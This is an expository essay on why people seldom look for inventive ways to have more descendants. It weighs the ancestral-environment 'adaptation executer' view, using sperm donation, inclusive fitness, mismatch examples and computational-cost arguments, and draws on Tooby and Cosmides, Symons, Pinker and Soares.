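# Why people do not search inventively for ways to have more descendants, and whether the ancestral environment explains it

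## What people do not do, and why that is a puzzle

Natural selection makes heritable variants that lead to more offspring more common over the generations. It shaped the human body and, on most accounts, much of the human mind. Yet people seldom look for inventive ways to have more descendants, as they do to increase crop yields or bank balances. Biologists, anthropologists, economists and philosophers disagree about why. The most familiar explanation is based on the conditions in which human motives evolved, but there are several competing explanations.

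Sperm donation is the usual example. The essay *ethical sperm donation*, by the writer Gwern, cites a forecast by Ole Schou of the Danish sperm bank Cryos that the average Cryos donor will have 25 children and some will have more than 100. Wendy Kramer, who founded a registry that connects donors with their offspring, has met men who were shocked to learn they had fathered more than 200 children.

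In an ordinary outbreeding population, a rare gene in the father has a one-half chance of reaching each child (Fromhage and Jennions 2019, *The Strategic Reference Gene*). A father of two can therefore expect to pass on 2 × ½ = 1 copy. Twenty-five donor children add 25 × ½ = 12.5 copies, which takes him from 1 to 13.5. If, for illustration, he spent a hundred hours on clinic visits, that would be four hours per child, which the parents of a newborn usually spend in a single morning. Schou has a business to promote, so his average may be too high, but even a fifth of it, five extra children, would raise the total to 3.5.

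Very few men donate sperm. Gwern thinks it unlikely that there are 30,000 to 60,000 or more active donors. Nate Soares, an AI-safety researcher who posts as So8res, argued in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022) that people do not aim at fitness. One commenter, TekhneMakre, added that sperm banks pay donors, whereas men who cared about spreading their genes would pay the banks. Another commenter, Martin Randall, did not find this conclusive. He said, without giving a source, that banks accept only 1 to 10 per cent of applicants, that customers then pass over many of those accepted, and that the rules on abstinence and regular attendance are hard to combine with looking for a partner.

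That explains why there are few donors better than it explains why so few men apply. At Randall's lowest figure, a one-in-a-hundred chance of 25 children, an applicant would gain a quarter of a child on average, and applying takes only a form and a test. Even if a hundred men applied for every donor accepted, the great majority of men would still not have applied.

Women have a similar but much more expensive option. Ben Pace, also replying to Soares, put the historical maximum at around 50 children per woman and suggested that a woman who had her eggs removed, and found or paid other women to carry them, could have 50 to 100. Shoshannah Tekofsky replied that any woman who tried this would face public condemnation and perhaps legal action, and that her children might suffer too. She may well be right about surrogacy on that scale, but her objection is much weaker against sperm donation, which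 is legal in many countries and largely private.

### Fitness and what counts towards it

Fitness is the expected contribution of an organism or a heritable trait to later generations, relative to the alternatives. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, follows the biologist Alan Grafen in treating fitness as a property of an animal's design, namely the average number of offspring that animals with that design produce. If lightning kills one of two identical twins at twenty, the dead twin was no less fit than the survivor, but he had less reproductive success, which is the number of surviving offspring a person has. Researchers cannot observe expectations directly, so they use reproductive success as a stand-in for fitness, which can mislead them. For example, Symons notes that even if fever helps mammals fight infection, the animals with the highest fevers may leave the fewest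 young because they were the sickest to begin with.

Fitness is also relative, so a trait can become rarer in a growing species or more common in one that is heading for extinction. One of Soares's commenters observed that humans seem to be doing rather well by accident, since there are now eight billion of them. But the size of the population is evidence that farming and medicine have succeeded, not that anyone's behaviour raises his or her fitness above a neighbour's.

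Relatives complicate the count. Inclusive fitness, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton introduced in 1964, is the reproduction an organism causes, its own and that of its relatives, with the relatives' part weighted by relatedness. Hamilton's rule follows from it: selection favours helping a relative when

rb > c

where c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number of extra offspring the relative gains, and r is their relatedness (one-half for full siblings, one-eighth for cousins). The philosopher Hannah Rubin, in *Inclusive Fitness and Kin Selection*, works with b = 2 and c = 1. Between full siblings that gives rb = 1, which only breaks even. Raise b to 3 and the help pays, at 1.5 against 1. For a cousin the same act returns 0.375 and does not. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane is famous for the quip that he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins, and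 both of those are the break-even point.

The rule also applies to the popular suggestion that people who forgo children make up for it by helping to raise nieces and nephews. For someone who gives up two children, c = 2. Their help would have to give their siblings more than four children who would not otherwise have existed or survived for the benefit to outweigh the loss. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Against Nature*, calls explanations of this kind strained, and this calculation supports his view.

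On Rubin's definition, relatedness is how much more likely the recipient of help is than the average member of the population to carry the gene in question. A commenter on Soares's post argued that helping humanity at large serves one's genes because all humans share nearly all their DNA. By this measure it does not, because a benefit that falls on everyone equally gives no variant an advantage.

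Careful definitions also count only the reproduction an individual causes. In Rubin's example, an organism has three offspring, one of them because a neighbour helped, and it helps the neighbour produce one more. Hamilton's method excludes the offspring due to the neighbour's help and adds the neighbour's extra offspring, weighted by relatedness. If the two are full siblings, the organism's inclusive fitness is 2 + ½ = 2.5. Including all three of its own offspring would give 3.5, but this would count the benefit of a gene for helping twice, once when its bearer gives help and again when its bearer receives it.

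Fromhage and Jennions defend the simpler sum, which they call the folk definition, as long as one compares what happens when the individual acts with what would have happened otherwise. In a university news release, *Organisms aim to maximize inclusive fitness in order to pass genes* (2019), Jennions says that stripping out the help an individual receives is hopeless in most real cases, because nobody can understand a queen bee apart from the help of her workers. The sperm donor's total depends little on which definition is used, but it does depend on what would have happened if he had not volunteered. If the clinic would have used his brother instead, the donor gains 25 children and the brother loses 25, each counting half as much, so the net effect of volunteering is equivalent to 12.5 children of the donor's own.

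### Why a trait spread and how it works

None of this describes what goes on in anybody's head. Biologists separate the question of why a trait spread from the question of how it works in the animal that has it. Pinker illustrates the difference with a remark by the linguist Derek Bickerton, who wrote that birds that mate outside their pair usually aim to make babies, while human adulterers usually try to avoid them. Pinker replies that the birds have no such aim, because they know nothing of reproduction. They mate because they want sex, and that desire exists because it led their ancestors to leave more chicks.

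Symons likewise argues that calling a trait an adaptation is a claim about the past, about which designs out-reproduced others and why. The human taste for sugar is an adaptation whether or not it benefits anyone now. He also argues that the role of selection in producing human psychology does not justify assuming that it includes a general "reproductive striving".

People often mistake the reason a trait spread for a hidden motive, as if a man who buys a sports car must really want grandchildren. The philosopher David Buller, in the text to which *Response to Buller* replies, calls inferring hidden motives from evolutionary function a misuse of Darwinism. Pinker, who is friendlier to evolutionary psychology, gives much the same warning.

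The distinction resolves one apparent contradiction, because a creature that selection built need not care about what selection favours. But selection might also have built an animal that wanted as many descendants as possible, so the harder question is why it did not build people that way. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, the essayist Eliezer Yudkowsky asks why people are not consciously obsessed with inclusive fitness, and how selection came to produce brains that would invent the condom.

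### Wanting children and looking for ways to have more

Writers on the subject make three different claims, which are that people's behaviour raises their fitness, that people want descendants, and that people search inventively for new ways to have them. One can accept each claim without accepting the next, but writers often argue for one with evidence for another.

We can tell whether a behaviour raises fitness by counting offspring, but we learn little about motives that way. Symons points out that people who step out of the way of oncoming trucks probably leave more children than people who do not. This does not show that they step aside in order to have more descendants. He also notes that people in industrial societies choose to have far fewer children than they could.

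Many people want children, as Soares grants. Tekofsky went further, saying that she knows people, most of them women, who make all their major decisions with the quality and number of their offspring in mind. She wrote a reply to Soares on that basis, *Deprecated: Some humans are fitness maximizers*, but withdrew it after concluding that she and Soares had been using "optimizer" in different senses. In her sense, a person who sees the best course but is too frightened to take it is still an optimizer.

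Her acquaintances may be just as she describes them, but people who want children usually want a particular number, and it is usually small. Someone who wants two children and has two is content. A fitness goal, the motive to have more descendants or spread one's genes for its own sake, has no such stopping point. It also differs from drives such as hunger, sexual desire or care for an infant, which are evolved motives with their own objects. Longing to hold a baby is a drive, and one baby can satisfy it.

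The claim at issue here is about inventive search, which means open-ended reasoning and experiment to find new means to an end. People do search this way for a first or second child, and fertility medicine exists because they did. But hardly anyone has asked how to use the resulting techniques to have thirty children. The gap between what people do and what an inventive seeker of fitness would do appears at about the point where the ordinary wish for a family is satisfied. Pinker acknowledges a few exceptions, whom he calls "weirdos", including a fertility doctor who inseminated patients with his own semen and the donors to a sperm bank for Nobel laureates.

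### The search that does happen

This is puzzling because people are inventive and pursue old motives by new means. They invented ice cream, which, as Yudkowsky notes in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, contains more sugar, fat and salt than anything in the environment where human taste evolved. Pinker's list of novelties includes films, pornography, and opiates in syringes. People also pursue wealth and rank through corporations and careers that did not exist in forager societies, and many put off having children to do so.

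People also do this without an industrial economy. Symons relays the anthropologist Robert Bailey's account of the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, among whom about half the men and a third of the women smoked recently introduced tobacco and cannabis. Bailey had known Efe to walk four and a half hours to a village, work there for two hours and walk back the same day, all for a supply that would last twelve hours. Heavy smokers passed up chances to earn food and goods, which left them poorer, and wealthier Efe men tended to be the ones who got wives. These smokers planned, travelled and bargained for a pleasure with no ancestral precedent, even though it probably reduced their reproduction somewhat.

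Sex is the most awkward case, because people have put a great deal of ingenuity into finding ways to enjoy it without having children. If people can invent ways to satisfy hunger, vanity and lust that no ancestor had, the question is why they lack a comparable desire for descendants.

### Soares's two offers

People may have such a motive and merely be bad at acting on it. Soares offers two thought experiments to test whether anyone values fitness for itself. In one, a stranger offers to remove your enjoyment of scenery and art and install a module that serves the same evolved functions, such as drawing you to safe places with plenty of food, but does so through unemotional reasoning with more foresight. If you worry that having no feeling for art would put off potential partners, the stranger will make you just attractive enough to compensate. Someone who valued fitness for itself would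 accept, but Soares would refuse, and he expects that you would too.

In the other offer, someone will kill you now and use your atoms to build an entity that does nothing but promote the inclusive fitness of your particular genes, as effectively as those atoms can. For anyone who valued fitness above all, this would be close to the best offer imaginable. Most people, Soares supposes, would find it abhorrent. He adds that he would accept death and replacement if the successor served his own considered values, which shows that fear of dying is not why he would refuse this offer.

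Not everyone gives the expected answers. One commenter, Pasha Kamyshev, said that he would consider giving up visual enjoyment for ten more children with his wife and the means to give them a good start in life, and that he does care whether his children have genomes. He found the second offer too abstract to answer, but pointed to soldiers who die for the good of their families and nations. Randall objected that announcing you would trade beauty, or your life, for more copies of your genes is a poor way to attract a partner or keep friends, so someone shrewdly pursuing fitness would also say no. Alex Flint replied that people can still ask themselves the question in private. Randall answered that people lie badly, so a mind built for fitness might do best to deceive itself too.

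Carried to its logical conclusion, Randall's reply means that nothing people could say or think would count against the hypothesis. But their behavior still could, because an agent that conceals its pursuit of descendants should at least be having them. A man could, for instance, discreetly donate to a sperm bank with little harm to his reputation.

Anyone who sincerely refuses the offers has other values that outweigh fitness. That is enough to support Soares's basic claim that people regularly trade fitness off against other things. But refusing does not show that they give fitness no weight. Soares concedes that no psychologically small change to a person would greatly raise their fitness, since selection would presumably have produced it already. So people's actual motives may have served fitness about as well as any nearby alternative, even though those motives were not aimed at fitness.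 The offers also do not explain why human motives came out this way.

Explanations differ for why people do not search inventively for ways to have more descendants. The best-known is that a handful of separate drives led to children reliably enough in the ancestral environment that a fitness goal would have added little. The ancestral environment here means the past conditions under which selection favoured a given trait, weighted by how often they recurred. Another explanation is that no brain could work out which of its possible acts would raise fitness, or that doing so would take far more resources than it could spare. In some economic models, selection accumulates information over thousands of generations about what leads to descendants, which no individual could gather in a lifetime, and this information takes the form of tastes. Other researchers dispute how far people's behaviour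 departs from the pursuit of reproductive success, and argue that people do pursue it where conditions allow. A more philosophical answer is that selection has no goal of its own, so it could not have passed one on to people.

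## The view that ancestral conditions made separate drives enough

Around 1990, researchers who applied evolution to human behaviour disagreed about whether selection had built people to maximise fitness. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar had suggested that the variety of social customs comes from one underlying rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity". Symons answered that no such rule exists in the human mind. The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides gave the same answer in *The Past Explains the Present* (1990). In their view, people have many separate drives and keep acting on them whether or not this leads to descendants.

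Cosmides and Tooby (1995), in *From Evolution to Adaptations to Behavior*, call organisms "adaptation executors, and not fitness pursuers". An adaptation executor runs mechanisms that evolved in the past and does not aim at fitness itself. Their example is Susan, who salts her eggs. They think the useful questions are how the human liking for salt works and how it helped people in the Pleistocene, more than 10,000 years ago, when they needed salt and had to find it. They think it is a mistake to ask how salting her eggs raises Susan's fitness.

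### How selection builds a drive

Symons sets out the steps by which a sexual preference evolves, and the same steps apply to any drive. First, ancestors must differ, partly for genetic reasons, in how strongly they respond to a cue, a sign the senses can detect, such as a sweet taste or an infant's cry. The cue must also correlate with something that affects reproduction. If people who respond more strongly leave more descendants on average because of that response, the genetic variants behind it spread until almost everyone has them.

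An inherited response can spread even if its advantage is very small and nobody knows what it is good for. Suppose that people with a variant that produces the response raise 2.02 children on average and everyone else raises 2.00. In the simplest model, which ignores chance and the complications of sexual inheritance, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by 1 per cent each generation. After 1,000 generations, the ratio has grown about 21,000-fold (1.01^1000), so a variant that began in one person in 10,000 has spread to about two-thirds of the population.

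Nor does the response have to help every time. Cosmides and Tooby (1987), in *From Evolution to Behavior*, say that a trait need only be of benefit on balance, which amounts to

pG > (1 − p)L

where p is the share of occasions on which the trait helps, G is the gain when it does, and L is the loss when it does not. Tooby and Cosmides give the example of a tree that might conceal a predator. Say that it conceals one on 5 occasions in 100, that avoiding the tree then saves a life worth 1,000 units, and that the detour otherwise costs 1 unit. The left side comes to 50 and the right side to 0.95. A fear of such trees will spread, although on 95 occasions in 100 the frightened person walks further for nothing.

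Selection cannot fit behaviour to one person's situation, because a single event does not spread a design through a species. It also cannot prepare anyone for conditions that have yet to occur. Cosmides and Tooby conclude that organisms should be well adapted to situations that were common and important in their past, and not at all to those that were rare and unimportant. Sperm banks did not exist in the Pleistocene, so selection could not have adapted people to use them.

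### The ancestral environment and mismatch

By "ancestral environment", Tooby and Cosmides mean a statistical composite of past conditions, weighted by how often each condition recurred and how much it affected fitness. People tend to picture the African savanna instead. Each trait has its own composite, so the ancestral environment of the eye differs somewhat from that of language. Symons adds that two primate species can evolve side by side in the same trees and still have different ancestral environments, because they are adapted to different features of those trees.

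On this definition, saying that modern people live in a novel environment means only that at least one feature to which they are adapted has moved outside its past range. Gravity and most conditions inside the womb have stayed within theirs. But where a relevant feature has changed, a trait that used to raise fitness may no longer do so, which biologists call mismatch. Cosmides and Tooby give the example that our ability to walk does not help us once something has chased us off a cliff.

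The Israeli kibbutzim are a better example. They raised unrelated boys and girls together in small groups from an early age, and the children grew up with little sexual interest in one another. Tooby and Cosmides attribute this to the Westermarck mechanism, in which close company in the first years of life acts as a cue of kinship and dampens later sexual interest. This prevented inbreeding in the past, when a child's constant companions were usually relatives, but in the kibbutz it ruled out suitable partners.

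Tooby and Cosmides do not need to find a hidden benefit in avoiding romance with one's nursery companions, whereas someone who believed that people pursue fitness would. The case is also stronger evidence for their view than most, because anyone can think of an ancestral reason for a familiar taste after the fact, but it is hard to guess how a communal nursery will affect people's love lives without some idea of the mechanism.

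### Sugar, sex and infants

The standard example of mismatch is the taste for sugar and fat. For most of the past, calories were scarce, and sweetness was a good sign of them. People who liked sweet things ate more of them, survived lean seasons more often and had more children, without needing to foresee any of this. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky points out that the benefit of eating sugar in autumn may be a baby the following summer, but an apple tastes good at once, so the brain only has to work out how to get more apples.

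Chocolate is now cheap, and *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* describes how the same taste can have the opposite result, in which a person eats chocolate, gains weight, gets fewer dates and has fewer children. Saccharin is sweet but has no nutritional value at all. Yudkowsky is right that someone with the deliberate goal of spreading their genes would have no reason to make a habit of eating cookies. But he goes too far when he claims that such a person would never eat one unless they were starving, because one cookie makes no measurable difference to anyone's fitness and refusing it might offend the host.

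At least two drives, acting in turn, led people to have and raise children. People who wanted sex had it, and some of it led to pregnancy. The infant's cries and appearance then set off a second drive, to feed and protect it. Spacing births needed no plan either, because nursing suppresses ovulation, as Cosmides and Tooby mention. A couple could therefore raise several children without either of them having wanted a child beforehand. Both drives were needed, one to produce infants and the other to keep them alive, and together they had most of the effect that a wish for children would have had.

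Contraception lets couples have sex without conceiving, much as saccharin provides sweetness without the calories. *Thou Art Godshatter* notes that people have no instinctive revulsion at condoms, and sex is pleasurable whether or not it could produce a child. When sex between fertile men and women regularly led to conception, a mechanism that made the pleasure depend on the chance of conception would have made little difference. The drive to care for infants cannot make up for the lost conceptions, because it responds to signals such as crying, which require a child to exist already.

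People do still want children. Tooby and Cosmides suggest that imagining an event sets off many of the same responses as living through it, and that people use those responses to judge their plans. Someone without children can picture a baby, feel some of the tenderness that a real one would produce, and decide to have one. If the wish works this way, it makes sense that it fades after two or three children, and that the thought of a hundred offspring in other people's homes does not appeal to most men.

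### Inventiveness in the service of old rewards

But people can reason, and one might expect reasoning to correct the drives when conditions change. The biologist Richard Alexander and the anthropologist Paul Turke made a similar argument. They thought consciousness, which lets people imagine the results of different actions, is general enough to keep human behaviour close to what fitness requires even in modern societies.

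Tooby and Cosmides agree that planning is an evolved ability and that it allowed humans to live in new habitats. They object that a planner has to be able to recognise success. Fitness is a long-term result that nobody can observe at the time of acting, so planners have to aim at things that used to go along with it. For example, an angry person may plan carefully to injure whoever wronged them. Tooby and Cosmides argue that anger evolved because it deterred people from doing wrong, but the angry person does not have to think about deterrence. They also make the further claim that a general-purpose fitness-seeking mind is impossible in principle.

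*Thou Art Godshatter* argues that animals learned from rewards such as the taste of food for millions of years before any could reason far ahead. When reasoning appeared in human ancestors, they used it to obtain the rewards they already sought, which required a much smaller change to the brain than rebuilding it around one goal. Yudkowsky's two essays are popular restatements of the view rather than further evidence for it, and *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* credits a 1992 chapter by Tooby and Cosmides.

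If the view is right, people should be quick to invent things that supply the old cues without producing descendants, and slow to take an interest in ways of having descendants that lack those cues. The first prediction is easy to confirm with familiar cases such as ice cream and pornography. Tooby and Cosmides add many other pursuits that do nothing for fitness, including romance novels, hiking and doing evolutionary biology. Sperm banks fit the second prediction, since they offer a man offspring but no sex with a partner and no baby to hold.

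Tooby and Cosmides also cited the Hutterites, a religious group in North America who averaged more than ten children per family. The Hutterites had done this for years by following a few simple steps that anyone could copy, but hardly anyone did. They attracted less attention than a film actress in a low-cut dress. Outsiders may still give descendants some weight, since raising ten children is exhausting and most people have other plans. But if the group had found an equally simple way to become rich, many people would have copied it, however hard the work.

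### Three readings, and the objection from money

When people say that the ancestral environment explains the gap, they may mean any of three things:

- (a) The new means did not exist. There were no sperm banks or fertility clinics, so selection could not have given people a desire to use them.
- (b) Inventive search for descendants would not have paid. Even people who wanted as many descendants as possible would have found few ways to do better than the drives already did.
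- (c) Selection could not readily have built a fitness goal. It would have required too many changes to the brain at once, or knowledge that nobody had.

Writers often move between (a), (b) and (c) without saying so. The sugar example suggests (a), since the change was in the supply of sweets. *Thou Art Godshatter* relies mostly on (c), because it says that selection cannot redesign a whole mind at once. Cosmides and Tooby's claim that selection does little about rare situations is closer to (b).

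A simple objection to (a) is that money did not exist in the Pleistocene either, yet people have devised everything from pawnshops to derivatives to get more of it. If something's absence from the ancestral past were enough to explain why people take no interest in it now, they should be as indifferent to money as they are to sperm banks.

Defenders of the view can explain the interest in money. Tooby and Cosmides give the example of people who plan thefts to get money for artificial opiates, where both the money and the drug are new means to an old pleasure. Symons counts sensual pleasure, self-esteem, status, sexual partners and useful friends among the things people basically want. Money helps people get all of these, while donating sperm helps only through the fee. But defenders who explain the interest in money this way give up (a). If people readily take up new means to things they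 already want, the missing goal needs explaining, not the missing means.

Money is easy to learn about because a person who spends it can be eating within the hour, whereas a sperm donor may never meet his children. That probably helps to explain why money caught on, but it isn't enough to defend (a). For a man who wanted descendants, the news that he had 25 of them would be a reward, and he would learn from it soon enough. The donor has nothing to learn from only if we assume that he lacks the goal, which is what we were trying to explain.

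Reading (a) still explains why nobody craves a visit to a fertility clinic as they crave sugar, and why the old drives produced fewer children once contraception was available. But it does not explain why people who know how to have more children do not want more. As Symons says, people do know how, because everyone has seen couples of ordinary means with very large families.

The natural reply is that a further goal of having descendants would have changed little where the drives already produced children. A couple in the past who felt sexual desire and an urge to care for babies would already have had sex often enough to conceive about as soon as nursing allowed, and would already have fed and guarded their children. An intense wish for descendants would have made a difference only where the drives led them to do something else. If that was uncommon, selection for the wish was weak. Cosmides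 and Tooby say that designs which help only in very rare situations spread slowly, or not at all if the benefit does not outweigh the resources the body uses to run them.

This reply is good but incomplete, because weak selection can have large effects given enough time. Suppose that the wish made a difference to only one person in a hundred, and gave that person 2 per cent more surviving children. The average advantage would be 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, or 0.02 per cent. Tooby and Cosmides take the last 50,000 generations as a reasonable span for the evolution of complex traits. In the same simple model as before, a 0.02 per cent advantage over that span multiplies the ratio of carriers to non-carriers by about 22,000, roughly as much as a 1 per cent advantage does in 1,000 generations. Symons himself says that effects too small to detect can matter greatly over evolutionary time.

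So it is not enough for the drives to have worked well. Either the wish must also have reduced the number of surviving children, or no variant that produced it ever arose, which is a form of (c). The reduction could have been small. If the time and worry spent scheming for descendants lowered the number of surviving children by 0.03 per cent on average, the wish would have died out. That seems quite possible, but it is an additional assumption.

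Status raises a different problem, because people pursue rank with no obvious stopping point, so selection was evidently able to build at least one open-ended motive. Children are easier to see and count than rank is, so it is hard to believe that selection could not also have built an open-ended desire for more children. Reading (c) is much more plausible for a desire to spread one's genes, since nobody had the concept of a gene. For a desire to have as many children as possible, the view depends mostly on (b), and so on whether wanting more children would have led to more who survived.

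### Faster evolution and a more varied past

Critics say this view leaves out too much recent evolution. In Scientific American's *Fast-Evolving Brains Helped Humans out of the Stone Age*, the biologist Kevin Laland says researchers have found hundreds of changes in the human genome that appeared within tens of thousands of years, some in genes active in the brain. He thinks it implausible that so much could change without affecting how the brain works, though he allows that rapid brain evolution is not inevitable. If he is right, human psychology may lag much less behind modern conditions than Tooby and Cosmides supposed.

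Tooby and Cosmides had answered a version of this in 1990. Turke had asked why the last 500 generations should matter less than the 500 before them. Tooby and Cosmides replied that the last 500 matter no less, but that the proper comparison is with the last 50,000, which count for a hundred times as much. They also distinguished simple traits from complex ones. A change to a single gene can spread quickly, and they accept adult milk digestion in herding peoples as an example. A complex psychological mechanism takes far longer to evolve because it depends on many genes, each of which has to spread. Hundreds of recent genetic changes could therefore have left the basic drives much the same, and Laland does not name a drive that has changed.

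The speed of evolution over the last 10,000 years matters less to the gap than it might seem. Human tastes have had some 400 generations to evolve in response to farming, so Laland's criticism should make us wary of confident Stone Age explanations of diet. But the contraceptive pill has been available for only about three generations, far less time than even the rapid evolution he describes took.

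Laland also argues that if humans were adapted only to the Pleistocene, their numbers should have fallen when they moved into cities. But population growth mostly reflects farming and medicine, and Tooby and Cosmides point out that a rise from about five million people to five billion by the time they wrote would hide the effects of even a large number of drives that no longer raise fitness. Laland's other argument is that people build environments that are well suited to their biology. People do design their surroundings to satisfy their drives, as a sweet shop satisfies the taste for sugar, but the better they get at it, the easier it becomes to satisfy a drive without the result that once followed.

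Turke also complained that the idea of an ancestral environment turns a varied past into a "featureless monolith". Tooby and Cosmides reply that a statistical composite can contain as much variation as the past did, and that adaptations can respond to that variation. For example, in one species of cleaner fish, individuals begin life as females, and the largest fish in the group becomes male. The adaptation is the rule that governs this change, rather than either sex itself.

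The number of children people want might depend on conditions in a similar way. Turke and another anthropologist, Patricia Draper, suggested that prosperous women in industrial societies may have few children because they live far from their relatives. In the past, a woman with few kin nearby was short of help, so today a woman with a good income but no family nearby may feel poorer than she is. Tooby and Cosmides call the idea promising. If it is right, the wish for children is itself mismatched to modern conditions.

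Because the composite can include any pattern of past conditions, it rules nothing out until someone specifies those conditions. Tooby and Cosmides admit that it sounds circular to infer the past from adaptations and adaptations from the past. They answer that each species has hundreds or thousands of adaptations, which together narrow down the possibilities, much as a set of equations can fix the values of several unknowns. That is reasonable for a mechanism that researchers can study, such as the one behind the kibbutz results, but it helps less with a motive that people lack, since a missing desire leaves no design to examine. To find out whether such a desire would have led to more descendants, researchers have to look at how foragers lived and how many of their children survived.

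## The view that fitness is too costly to compute, and the case against it

In their 1992 chapter, Tooby and Cosmides also argue that a brain can hold goals such as staying warm or protecting an infant, but that the goal of maximising fitness, or of having the most offspring one can, is "probably impossible to instantiate in any computational system". If they are right, it hardly matters how foragers lived, because selection could never have given people a fitness goal, however useful it would have been.

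A weaker claim is that selection could have produced such a goal, but that the goal would have done our ancestors more harm than good. Critics often refute the claim that selection could not have produced it, but not this weaker one.

### What a fitness-seeker would have to work out

Cosmides and Tooby use the example of a tiger bounding towards you. If fitness were your only motive, you would have to compare running, climbing and standing still by the number of descendants each would lead to, and the tiger would reach you before you finished. Fear makes you climb a tree without any calculation.

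Slower decisions have more consequences to work through. Suppose that every month for twenty years, a young woman makes a two-way choice that affects her family life, such as whether to move camp. Those 240 choices allow 2^240 possible sequences, or about 10^72. To rank them exactly, she would have to predict how many children each sequence leads to, how many of those children survive, and how many they have in turn. Many of these results would come after her death. They would also depend on her husband, his relatives and her rivals, who would change their own plans in response to hers.

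It is not obvious what a person trying to maximise her fitness should count. *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* (2012), by the legal scholar Thomas Brennan and the economist Andrew Lo, gives an example in which animals nest either in a valley or on a plateau. In the 75 per cent of generations that are sunny, valley nesters have three offspring each and plateau nesters have none. In the rest, which are rainy, plateau nesters have three each and valley nesters have none.

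An animal that wants as many offspring as possible should always choose the valley, where it can expect 2.25 offspring, compared with 0.75 on the plateau. In Brennan and Lo's simulation, animals that always did so grew from 10 to almost 16 million in 13 generations, then all died out when it rained. The type that does best in the long run chooses at random, with a 75 per cent chance of picking the valley. Few human choices are this extreme, but an animal could always make the choice with the most expected offspring and still belong to a type that dies out.

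Calculation also takes energy and time. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and a parent who is thinking about descendants is not gathering food. The philosopher David Spurrett, in *The Descent of Preferences* (2018), argues that animals evolve preferences, meaning inner states that represent the expected value of an outcome or an action, because preferences help them choose efficiently. But preferences take resources to produce and process, and no animal has preferences for everything it could do. An animal also doesn't need to represent its overall goal, since it can reproduce by pursuing food, water, rest and mates separately.

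One of Spurrett's examples is the reed-warbler, a bird in whose nest cuckoos sometimes lay. Telling its own eggs from a cuckoo's is very important to its reproduction, but the two can look almost the same. The warbler can do fairly well without any concept of offspring if it tends to reject an egg when it has not yet laid any itself, or when it has recently seen a cuckoo nearby.

In *Recent Developments in Evolution and Economics* (2004), the economist Larry Samuelson figuratively describes Nature as an employer who decides what her workers should want. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, and an agent tries to maximise its expected value. Samuelson suggests that computational limits may force Nature to give people simpler utility functions than her own objective, either because people could not do the calculations in time or because Nature could not code the right function into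 them. He treats lack of information as a separate problem, since even a brain with unlimited computing power cannot deduce facts it has no evidence for.

### People already plan for distant ends

People already pursue goals just as remote and uncertain as having more descendants, which is a problem for the claim that they could not pursue fitness as a goal. A thirty-year-old who saves for retirement does not know what she will earn, what prices will be, or when she will die. Pinker's essay in Discover mentions people who put off having children to advance their careers, and others who take vows of celibacy. A monk may organise his whole life around getting into heaven, though he cannot check whether anyone has succeeded. If people can pursue salvation, it is hard to see why grandchildren would be too remote a goal.

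A defender of the cost view could answer that these ends bring rewards along the way. The executive gets promotions and the monk gets the respect of his community, so ordinary drives probably explain much of their effort. But people who want descendants would have milestones too, such as a pregnancy, a birth, or a child's fifth birthday, and these are much easier to observe than progress towards heaven.

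People can also plan for what others might do. In *Epigenetic Rules and Darwinian Algorithms* (1990), Alexander describes defending himself in court after the highway patrol ticketed him. He had never been in a courtroom or met the prosecutor, and he did not know which of two patrolmen would testify. He spent almost all of the previous 24 hours imagining how the exchanges might go. He anticipated all but two of the situations that came up, and he won. One man's account of his own victory is weak evidence about people in general, but lawyers and generals plan this way for a living, considering a manageable number of likely developments and ignoring the rest.

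### A program that has not solved chess

People can want something without knowing the best way to get it. For example, most people who want to be rich do not know which investment is best.

Chess programs work in a similar way. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking six moves ahead, three for each side, means considering 35^6, or about 1.8 billion, lines of play. Nobody has worked the game out to the end. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, looked a limited distance ahead, scored the positions it reached by features such as the remaining pieces and king safety, and chose the move that led to the best score.

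A chess program like Deep Blue will give up its queen as soon as it finds a forced checkmate, because the queen's value is only a stand-in for winning. One could say that such a program pursues pieces and a safe king much as people pursue food and sex, but people do not set those pursuits aside when they find a more direct way to have descendants. A man who learns how many children he could have by donating sperm goes on pursuing the same things as before.

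The comparison with chess fails in three ways. The rules of chess define checkmate exactly, but no number of descendants counts as winning. Programmers can change a scoring rule and soon see whether it helps, because a chess game takes hours, whereas a human generation takes decades. The rules also determine which moves are legal, while nobody has a list of all the ways to have descendants, and people can invent new ones, such as the sperm bank.

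Because of these differences, a person with a fitness goal would pursue it badly, but could still have the goal, just as bad chess players still want to win. A more serious difference is that Deep Blue's programmers knew what winning was and wrote a test for it into the program. Natural selection has no programmer, so a mutation would have had to produce an equivalent test by chance, and it would have spread only if people had met enough situations in which it helped.

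### Adding a goal to the drives

The tiger example is a good argument against a mind whose only goal is fitness. Dunbar's single rule about rearing offspring comes close to describing such a mind. In the passage that Tooby and Cosmides (1990) quote, he also suspected that fewer than ten human traits would be truly universal.

But selection could have kept the drives and added a fitness goal to them. Hunger, fear, lust and tenderness would guide daily behaviour as they do now. The added goal would affect behaviour only when a person came across an obvious chance to have more surviving children, by giving them a further motive to take it. Alexander agrees with Cosmides and Tooby that a rule such as "maximize inclusive fitness" is useless as a guide to life without a great many narrower rules beneath it. In this design, the drives would supply those rules.

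The added goal would need very little calculation. The person would only have to judge whether taking an opportunity would probably lead to more surviving children than refusing it, not find the best of 10^72 possible lives. A sperm donor can see without an exact forecast that donating would give him more children, and a couple who can easily afford a fifth child face an even simpler choice. A few people do set out to have very many children, whatever their deeper reasons, so a human brain can evidently hold that aim.

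One objection is that the brain would have to check everything it came across for relevance to descendants, which would bring back all the calculation the design was supposed to avoid. But people notice when a neighbour mentions a job that pays twice as much, without examining every remark for its financial implications. Psychologists do not fully understand how people do this with so little calculation. Still, if people can notice opportunities to make money this way, they could presumably notice opportunities to have more children.

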